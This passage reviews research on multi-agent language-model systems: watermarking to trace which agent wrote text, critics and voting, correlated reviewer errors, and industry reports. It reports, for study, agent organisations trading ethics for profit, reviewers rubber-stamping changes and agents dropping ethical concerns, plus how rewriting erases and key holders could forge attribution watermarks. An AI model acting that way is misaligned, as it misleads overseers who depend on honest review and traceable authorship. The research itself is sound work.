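These shares are only as accurate as the model's judgment of which statements express the same idea, and Jiang, Zhu and Zhu don't claim that there is one correct map of a run. On medical questions answered by three agents, their rankings mostly agreed with those from rerunning the system with different subsets of agents (a rank correlation of 0.81), and took 85.7% fewer model calls. The researchers also found agents that contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage when they failed, so a small share of the credit doesn't clear an agent of blame.

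### Why style is weak evidence

If the records are missing, an auditor could try to identify each agent by its style, which works well when the agents run on different models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier that was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five companies' models had written a text. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) distinguished five coding products with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2%.

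Passages are harder to attribute when their writers are more alike. Sun, Yin and colleagues' accuracy fell to 59.8% when they tried to tell apart four sizes of the same model, where guessing would give 25%. When one model wrote with different methods of picking its next word, they could tell two methods apart between 50.0% and 59.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tested 2024 models, but the pattern should still hold because copies of one model have the same habits.

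Instances with different briefs write about different things, so a passage's subject can help an auditor find which instance wrote it. For example, a section on chargers probably came from the subagent that researched chargers. This helps least when two instances worked on the same subject, such as a section writer and the editor that revised its section.

### How Implicit Execution Tracing works

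Developers can instead make the copies write slightly differently on purpose. Implicit Execution Tracing, which Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, published in March, gives each agent its own watermark, a statistical pattern in its choice of words. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives every agent a secret key and lists the keys in a registry.
2. Before an agent writes a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The agent's key and the preceding text determine small adjustments to these scores, which make some tokens slightly more likely. The favoured tokens change from one position to the next.
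3. An auditor with the registry takes the finished text and calculates *x*(*j*,*a*), which measures how strongly agent *a*'s key favours the token at position *j*.
4. One token proves little, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens:

   *f*(*t*,*a*) = [*x*(*t*,*a*) + *x*(*t*+1,*a*) + … + *x*(*t*+*w*−1,*a*)] / *w*.

5. At each position, the auditor calculates *z*(*t*), the lead of the highest-scoring agent over the runner-up. To find boundaries, the auditor adds up how far the lead has departed from its average *z̄* since the last boundary:

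   *C*(*t*) = Σ (*z*(*i*) − *z̄*).

The next boundary is where *C*(*t*) is furthest from zero, provided that distance passes a set threshold. This is called change-point detection.
6. The auditor assigns each stretch between boundaries to the agent whose key scores highest in it.

Suppose a window of the bus report scores 0.30 with the charging writer's key, 0.02 with the purchasing writer's and −0.01 with the editor's. The charging writer leads by 0.28 and is the likely author. The other keys score close to zero because they did not influence the charging writer's words. The lead shrinks as the window moves into the purchasing section and includes text by both writers.

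### How well it identifies the writers

Nian, Cao and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents, all running the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They joined the agents' messages into one text without names. Token accuracy is the share of tokens credited to the right agent. Overlap for each agent is the number of tokens that the agent wrote and the method credited to it, divided by the number that the agent wrote, the method credited to it, or both. They then averaged overlap across the agents.

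| Method | Token accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.19–0.32 | 0.11–0.19 |
| Comparing the text with a profile of each agent | 0.73–0.77 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Older watermarks, with one key per agent | 0.74–0.84 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 0.82–0.87 | 0.81–0.84 |

The prompted models did badly, but they are a weak comparison. Older watermarks with separate keys came within 2 to 7 percentage points of the new method's token accuracy, so giving each agent its own key accounts for much of the benefit. The new method's advantage in overlap is larger, at 8 to 19 points. The profiles did surprisingly well given that the agents were copies of one model, perhaps because the agents wrote about different things.

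Unused keys in the registry hardly reduced token accuracy, which fell from 0.863 to 0.860 with four agents and twelve possible keys. The watermark had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics, although a small loss would be hard to detect with 100 problems of each kind.

The method worked best with windows of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so it suits paragraphs better than single facts. It can't show which instance wrote "412", for example, because the number is far too short to carry a recognisable pattern. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that its text watermark, SynthID, is also less effective on factual answers, where a model has less freedom to vary its words.

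#### Failure attribution without names

Nian, Cao and colleagues also tested whether recovered authorship helps find the agent at fault, using failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of the original traces, depending on which of three prompting methods was used. When the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%. Implicit Execution Tracing raised it to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

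The near-zero scores are almost inevitable, because a judge can't name the right agent if every agent in the trace is called "Agent". The restored scores are also poor, given that the researchers mainly used Who&When's CaptainAgent runs, for which Liao and colleagues put random guessing at 29.1%. The results show that the method can put names back on a transcript, but not that the restored transcript is good enough to find the agent at fault. The method helped more clearly when the researchers kept the names but scrambled the boundaries between messages, raising accuracy from 25–34% to 35–37%.

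#### What the method takes for granted

Every agent has to apply its key as it writes, so the method can't identify which agent wrote text that already exists. Developers who use a commercial model through its provider's interface often can't adjust its token scores, and would need the provider to do it. The auditor also has to trust the registry. Anyone who has an agent's key could write text that appears to come from that agent, and Nian, Cao and colleagues don't attempt to prevent such forgery. The watermark is therefore weak evidence in a dispute with a supplier that holds all the keys.

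### Rewriting for coherence removes the evidence

In these tests, each agent's messages stayed largely as written, whereas an editor of a joint report may change every paragraph. Light changes reduce accuracy only a little. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4%, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by 5.3%. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers gave the method the correct boundaries.

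Nian, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the pattern. Google DeepMind warns that SynthID's confidence scores can fall greatly when someone thoroughly rewrites a text. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) cites a finding that watermarks placed in code, through variable names and interchangeable code patterns, survived rewriting by a model in at most 1.6% of cases.

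Editing also breaks up any watermark that remains. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) points out that the surviving watermarked words may be few and scattered. Implicit Execution Tracing looks for continuous stretches by one agent, so a sentence that combines half a clause from each of two section writers with the editor's own words doesn't fit its assumptions.

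An editor with its own key would replace the section writers' watermarks with its own. The auditor would correctly identify the editor as the passage's author but lose the evidence of who wrote the earlier version. The more thoroughly an editor unifies a text, the less an auditor can learn from it about the instances that contributed.

Developers therefore need to log the edits too. The surrounding program can save the draft before each round of editing, compare it with the result, and record which instance made each change. The editor can add its reason and the earlier passages it used. Suppose the purchasing section had "412 buses, including reserves" and the editor changed it to "380 buses" to match the charging section. A watermark in the final report would at best identify the editor. The edit log would also show that the purchasing writer had included the larger count and explained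 it, and that the editor had removed both the count and the explanation.

The program can establish what changed without the editor's account, but it depends on that account for the reason and the list of earlier passages.

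## Tests of reviewers, editors and lead writers

An edit log can show that an editor changed 412 buses to 380, but not whether any agent could have noticed the mistake. That depends on what the reviewing agents could read and what they could do about any problem they found.

### What each role sees and may do

Developers use words like "reviewer", "editor" and "critic" loosely, and one agent often does more than one of these jobs. The table separates them.

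| Role | Reads | May | Failures at a seam that it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | One part and the criteria for it | Report faults | A part that breaks a shared rule, if the criteria include that rule |
| Cross-reader | Several parts side by side | Report conflicts | Clashing figures, definitions or interfaces, and a missing part if it also has the full request |
| Integrator | The parts and usually the request | Change the parts | The same as a cross-reader, and it can repair them |
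| Critic | Whatever the design gives it | Block release | Only those that its reading reveals |
| Final writer | Findings or drafts | Rewrite the whole | Clashing styles and terms, and any conflict visible in what it reads |

A critic with a veto can still miss conflicts with sections it hasn't read. If it reads only the section on charging, it will probably approve 380 charging points, because nothing in that section looks wrong. A cross-reader without a veto would find the conflict with the purchasing section but couldn't stop the report from going out.

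A reviewer who sees the whole report can still miss errors that a narrower check would catch. The claim that the buses will cover 210 km in winter contradicts nothing else in the report, so a cross-reader could easily pass it. A checker that has only that sentence and the original trial could see that the trial's buses had diesel heaters. Integrators and final writers can also create new mismatches, so someone has to check the text again after they finish.

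### Critics that can block a result

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, January 2026) describes a financial analysis system that relies on vetoes. A planner writes the plan and the criteria for success, and the user approves them before any work starts. Other agents write and run the code. Critics then compare the results with the criteria, and if a critic rejects something, the team must try again. The user hears about it only if the team keeps failing. The critics use models from a different company than the agents that write the code do.

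The researchers counted what happened in 522 sessions with real users:

| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Sessions resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 |
| Code critic | 392 | 337 |
| Chart critic | 392 | 7 |
| Output critic, which judges the result as a whole | 48 | 7 |

Users rejected the results of the remaining 41 sessions, which gives a success rate of 92.1%. This is the measured rate at which users accepted results, and a user can accept a wrong number. The researchers also infer that 75% of sessions originally contained an error, because critics intervened in 392 of the 522. They couldn't measure how often a critic rejected work that was already correct, so the true share could be lower.

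Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also calculate the failure rate by multiplying the rates for each stage, and they say this treats the critics' misses as independent. The result, 7.8%, matches the observed 7.9%. But the match is guaranteed, because each rate describes only the sessions that got past the stage before:

(392/522) × (48/392) × (41/48) = 41/522.

The same would be true however strongly the critics' mistakes were related, so the calculation is no evidence of independence.

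The output critic comes closest to a cross-reader, and it resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions that reached it. The researchers attribute the other 41 to ambiguous requests, users' preferences and unusual cases such as fiscal-year boundaries, where the critics lacked the information they needed. Their example of a seam failure is one subagent assuming that the fiscal year ends in December while another assumes March. They don't report how often the critics caught such a conflict. The catches they describe in detail are the kind a checker makes, such as finding that the system had failed to extract the invoice numbers from a set of healthcare bills.

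The researchers also ran one accounting task repeatedly. The team of agents found the right discrepancy in 18 of 20 runs, and a single agent found it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The team also took more than twice as long. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones.

The critics' work is costly. In the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt, customers spent 38.6% of their credits on the repeat attempts.

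### Voting, and an error rate that nobody measured

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use votes instead of critics. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Their system works as follows:

1. A planner splits the job into small actions, each with one correct answer.
2. Five instances carry out each action separately, preferably on models from different companies.
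3. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins.
4. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds more instances, up to 13.
5. A model picks the best answer from the winning group and passes it to the actions that depend on it.

If each of *n* instances errs with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is

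Σ C(*n*,*k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* instances from *n*. For five instances that each err 5% of the time, this gives 0.116%.

Patel and colleagues present error rates of 0.11% with five votes and 3.4 per million with up to 13 votes as results from three kinds of office work. But they explain in their appendix that these rates follow from the formula, and they don't say how many actions they tested. At 3.4 errors per million, they would have needed to check about 300,000 actions to expect one error.

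The formula also doesn't quite support the headline figure of 3.4 errors per million. For 13 votes it gives about 1.0, while 3.4 is the limit set by the standard. More importantly, the system starts with five votes and adds more on only about 11% of actions. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five instances would be wrong on about 30 actions per million. If their wrong answers matched, the system would accept them without adding votes.

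Shared errors make a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues estimate that errors by models from different companies have a correlation of about 0.08, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail together. Their own formula for correlated errors then gives

0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%,

or about 4,000 errors per million. That is still some twelve times better than one instance, but more than a thousand times worse than the headline. They conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. Solving the same formula for 13 votes gives about 0.00005.

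Voting also does little for coherence, because each vote covers only one action. Five instances could agree on 412 buses for the purchasing estimate while another five agree on 380 for the charging plan.

### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses 10 of them. If they miss different errors, together they catch all 100. If they miss the same ones, the second review finds nothing new and 10 errors remain. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of the 10 errors the first missed, so one error remains.

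Knowing that each reviewer misses 10% therefore only tells us that the joint misses lie somewhere between 0% and 10%. With a correlation of ρ between the reviewers' misses, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

This share equals 1% only when ρ is zero, which for two yes-or-no outcomes means they are independent. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The share can fall below 1% if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses, but a developer would need evidence that the reviewers in question do this.

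### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of one model probably do not make mistakes independently. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

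These are choices about what to make, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing. But a reviewer running the same model as the writer may well interpret "the fleet" the same way. Anthropic expects agents with more varied histories, or running different models, to behave less alike.

### Models from different companies also share errors

Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their errors often coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When one was wrong, each of the others thus had roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too. Two reviewers who each miss 10%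 of errors would both miss 6% if their misses had the same correlation.

A common summary of such results is the effective number of judges,

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which for these three is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. Frontier models from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). Errors of frontier models and small open-weight models were much less related, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models made more independent mistakes, but they also made more of them.

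Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with older models. Nine judges from seven model families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of questions, their nine votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from one set, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge roughly matched the majority vote on that set and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires an answer key. The "right" answers were majority opinions among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

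Votes mislead most when models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Patel and colleagues' assumption that wrong answers usually differ from one another fails badly on these questions.

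### A second review by the same model or a different one

All of these experiments asked models to pick an answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested reviewers that had to find the errors themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, including one internal contradiction. The same model reviewed the texts, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed them.

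Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, which isn't a significant difference. Having Claude review a text a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%. It found fewer of the planted errors (22.7%, down from 28.3%), and a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (21.0%, down from 26.2%). GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, which wasn't significantly better than Claude in a fresh conversation.

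The two models found partly different errors, however:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, each in a fresh conversation | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the texts where every review had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in the table may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

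Song's counts also show that the two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 94 × 86/150 ≈ 54 errors in common, but they missed 65 in common, a correlation of about 0.31.

In the result most relevant to coherence, GPT-5.4 found 53% of the planted contradictions, while Claude in a fresh conversation found 37%. On the tutorials, every review by another company's model scored higher than any of Claude's reviews of its own work, but on code Claude in a fresh conversation scored highest. This suggests that a second company's model is more useful for checking prose, though Song didn't test these differences for significance.

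The scoring may also have given Claude too little credit in the first round. The texts were in Korean, and a program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by shared keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in that round were in English. Each contradiction was within a text that one instance had written, so the study doesn't measure how well reviewers find conflicts between the work of several writers.

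Even the best reviewers produced many findings that didn't match a planted error. Only about 29% of GPT-5.4's findings matched one, although some of the others may have identified real mistakes that Claude made by accident. An integrator that acted on every finding would probably make many needless changes.

### When one agent holds the decisive fact

Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on what they all know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the worse option, but facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other was better.

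Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing would have given 50%, so for most models the discussion did not overcome the misleading facts. Agents sometimes didn't mention what only they knew, or mentioned it and then gave way to the apparent consensus. Anthropic designed every case so that the shared facts would mislead, so these rates don't show how often groups make this mistake in ordinary work.

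A veto could help here by letting the one agent that had read about the diesel heaters stop the report even if three others were satisfied. But it would also let an agent with bad information stop a good report. In a related test, an agent had to make decisions from the overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies by comparing the reports, as a cross-reader would. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would improve results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other.

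### Approval without checking

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) studied whole organisations of agents, including some in which agents had to approve one another's work. In each of the 12 tasks, the best business result conflicted with ethics. In ten, an "AI consultancy" advised a client, such as a bank that wanted more profit from poor borrowers. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, and each change needed another coder's approval. One program was to recommend news articles, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

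The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times. They scored the programs by their results, such as views and the share of misinformation, and had seven models grade the proposals. The table shows the difference between an organisation's average score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
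|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations did better at business and worse on ethics in all three settings. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of them, so dividing work doesn't always produce it. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with the OpenAI models they tested. They varied the structure of 90 consultancies and found that structure mattered less than the agents' instructions.

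Because models share errors, seven model graders provide weaker evidence than seven independent graders would. The researchers therefore had people rate 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. The raters weren't ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal. About a fifth of the original gap in the model graders' scores came from single agents refusing the job or proposing something else, which earned them high ethics scores.

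One of the news programs shows how a contradiction can survive in a system with reviewers. An agent wrote documentation saying that the program should keep misinformation below 20% of recommended articles. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article the priority

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

and put the highest first. The program therefore promoted misinformation, which made up 88% of its top 50 articles. A single agent given the same job subtracted points for misinformation and ended up with 20%, though this also missed the official target of 5%. The coding agents shared one workspace, so a cross-reader could have opened both files and seen that the sign was wrong. This particular failure looks more like a bug than a decision to put views before accuracy.

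The researchers read the transcripts and found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a change without comparing it with their own work. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent that wrote the ranking code to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. In the consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these concerns and left them out of later messages.

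Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is responsible. That is plausible, but they didn't run the software team without approvals, so they couldn't test it. They also don't report how often reviewers approved work without properly checking it.

### Which roles have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for having an integrator. In the later *CooperBench* runs, teams with a lead who merged the code did better than two equal agents, but those teams also had a task list and shared files. ChatDev also did better when it had to wait for its "chief technology officer" to confirm the reviews, which is close to a test of a veto. For prose, CogGen's reports were slightly less well organised without the revisions led by its reviewer, but the difference could be noise. Naming roles may do very little by itself.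 In Anthropic's game-building groups, prescribed teams and a "CEO" hardly changed the results.

Song's experiment supports adding a reviewer from another company to a model's review of its own work, but it doesn't show that reviews by two different models are better than two reviews by the stronger model. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recommend both vetoes and critics from a different company. They never ran their system with critics that could only advise, or with the same model in every role, so their results can't separate the effects of these choices. Anthropic used peer review and a separate arbiter in its search for security flaws, but it also made no comparison without them. Shen and colleagues propose agents that monitor the whole organisation and constraints on all its members, but leave both to future work.

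None of these experiments tested the kind of cross-reader the bus report needed, one with every shared figure, the source of each figure and the power to stop a report.

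## What operators of deployed systems report

Companies that run multi-agent systems see failures that benchmarks miss, some of which have little to do with language models. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that when Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Other failures show up only when a person looks at the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that testers noticed early versions tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers.

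These accounts are much weaker evidence of whether the extra agents helped. Most don't include a comparison with a single agent doing the same job on the same budget. Builders also choose what to publish. If ten teams attempt an ambitious project and only the one that succeeds writes about it, readers never see the nine failures. Most of the accounts below also come from companies that sell models or agents.

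### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system answers questions that need a lot of searching. Subagents do the searching, and the lead agent writes the report.

At first, the lead agent's briefs to its subagents were too short. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* retells Anthropic's example, in which the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three had followed the brief, which didn't specify a time period or divide the subject among them.

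Anthropic addressed this by having the lead write fuller briefs. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, each brief now contains an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. This should prevent most duplicated searches, but it does less to keep definitions consistent. A brief for the bus report could contain all four items and still not specify whether "the fleet" includes reserves.

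The lead was also bad at judging how much help it needed, and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead's instructions. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 searches or other tool calls, a comparison needs two to four subagents, and only complex research needs more than ten.

#### How large the gain was

A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored about 76.

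The team also used far more tokens. Arize's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic's estimates that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If those averages apply to the research test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

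Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic argues that dividing the work makes the extra token use possible, because a single agent's context fills up before it can read as much as a team can. This argument is more convincing for research than for code, where Lyu and colleagues found that a single agent did as well as a team at equal cost. Anthropic's comparison can't settle the question for research, because it didn't include a single agent with the larger token budget, such as one that saved notes and periodically cleared its context.

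#### Adding the citations afterwards

When the report is finished, a separate "CitationAgent" reads it together with the documents the subagents found and identifies where each citation should go. This lets the lead concentrate on the argument, and an agent that didn't write the report looks at its claims beside their sources.

But the CitationAgent looks for a passage that supports a sentence, which may not be the passage the sentence came from. It also can't cite a source for a conclusion that no source contains, such as the 210 km winter range in the bus report. In Guan's test on news summaries, 11% of sentences had no adequate citation when a model added the citations after writing.

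Anthropic also tries to preserve details by letting a subagent save its full findings to a file and send the lead only a reference. If the lead detects that it needs the full findings, it can open the file instead of relying on a summary.

### Cognition's rule of one writer

Walden Yan's *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working* (April 2026), a follow-up to *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, describes the few multi-agent designs that Cognition has built into Devin. According to a summary by the blog gu-log, in all of them writing stays "single-threaded" while other agents contribute "intelligence, not actions".

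In the first design, one agent writes the code and another, Devin Review, checks it without seeing the conversation that produced it. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request and that 58% of them are severe, or a little over one severe bug per pull request. These figures are useful to a customer, but they don't include how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many of its warnings are false. They also don't show that the fresh context matters. In Song's experiment, Claude found planted errors about as well in the conversation that had produced the text as in a new one.

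The second design lets the writing agent consult a different frontier model, a "smart friend", whose advice it can take or ignore. The third has a manager agent that divides a large job among other agents and collects the results. ZenML describes such teams working on week-long tasks that span several pull requests. Cognition has continued in this direction. It advertises on its product page, *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, that Devin splits big tasks across parallel agents. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* on a November product that can oversee software projects for days or weeks.

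The third design is hard to reconcile with the rule, because several agents write code at the same time. Presumably the rule applies to each piece of code, not to the whole project. If so, different agents' pull requests can still clash, and the manager has to find the conflicts. ZenML lists communication and delegation between agents among the problems that Cognition hasn't solved.

#### How far the two companies disagree

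Anthropic's research system follows Cognition's rule, since many agents read and one writes. The companies also give similar advice on code. According to Daily.dev's summary of *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic advises against using subagents for edits to the same file, steps that depend on one another, or work that requires the agents to communicate. Most of the suggested prompts in Anthropic's guide are for having subagents explore or review existing code. One is for having them fix errors in parallel, but in different packages.

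Most of the apparent disagreement between Anthropic and Cognition in 2025 came from the different tasks their systems did. LangChain pointed out that Anthropic was writing about a system that mostly reads and Cognition about one that mostly writes. But this difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because two of Anthropic's own projects had many agents writing at once and still produced something that worked.

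### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no lead and could not message one another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

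Each agent worked in its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

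This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It also worked when each agent tried to compile a different small program.

#### Why the agents collided

When 16 agents worked on compiling the Linux kernel, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The project moved no faster than it would have with one agent. The files that agents used to claim tasks couldn't help, because compiling the kernel was one enormous task.

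Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that builds the kernel correctly, to divide the task again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the problem.

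Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 files. In a full build, every agent gets stuck on the first one that fails. If each agent instead tests the new compiler on a random 5% of the files, its test will include one of the 20 on average, and any two agents' tests will usually include different ones. The agents can then fix different bugs at the same time.

Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled both files of a particular pair. Each file worked when GCC compiled the other. An agent that splits the suspect files in half can easily miss such a pair, because if one file lands in each half, both halves pass. Carlini used delta debugging to find these pairs. This method also tests each smaller group of suspects together with files from the other groups, so the pair eventually turns up in the same test. Two sections of a report that are each correct but contradict each other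 present much the same problem.

The approach requires a finished, correct product whose parts can be swapped with the new ones. The city has no correct bus report to borrow a section from.

#### How good the compiler was

The compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. It still needed GCC for one phase of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated was slow. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting code that broke earlier work, but further improvements still often broke other parts of the compiler.

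Some agents did work similar to editing. One merged duplicate code, because models often rewrite a function that already exists, and another criticised the design and restructured it. The resulting code seems to have been fairly coherent. Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, reviewed it for Modular and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. Carlini considered the code reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

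The project had no single-agent version for comparison, so its results don't show what the other 15 agents added. The choice of model clearly mattered, since Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same challenge and the best of them couldn't compile large programs. In August 2026, Anthropic's red team concluded that agents work well when another agent calls them like tools but perform poorly as peers without a hierarchy. Carlini's agents were peers, and the tests filled much of the role a lead would otherwise have had. Carlini spent most of the effort on those tests, and warned that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done.

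### A thousand agents and one proof

Anthropic's proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are an even larger example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents and a researcher had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

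Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Agents could query the graph for statements that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents rarely had to edit the same file.

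Martin describes a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One lead and 999 helpers used Git and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work. They reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a seventh of the length.

Not all of that improvement can be credited to the thousand agents, because they ran on a newer model and started with 47 results proved in the first attempt. They also had a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. The list probably helped coherence a great deal. The agent that proves a milestone and the agent that relies on it work from the same formal statement, which was fixed before the work began, and Lean rejects a proof that doesn't establish it.

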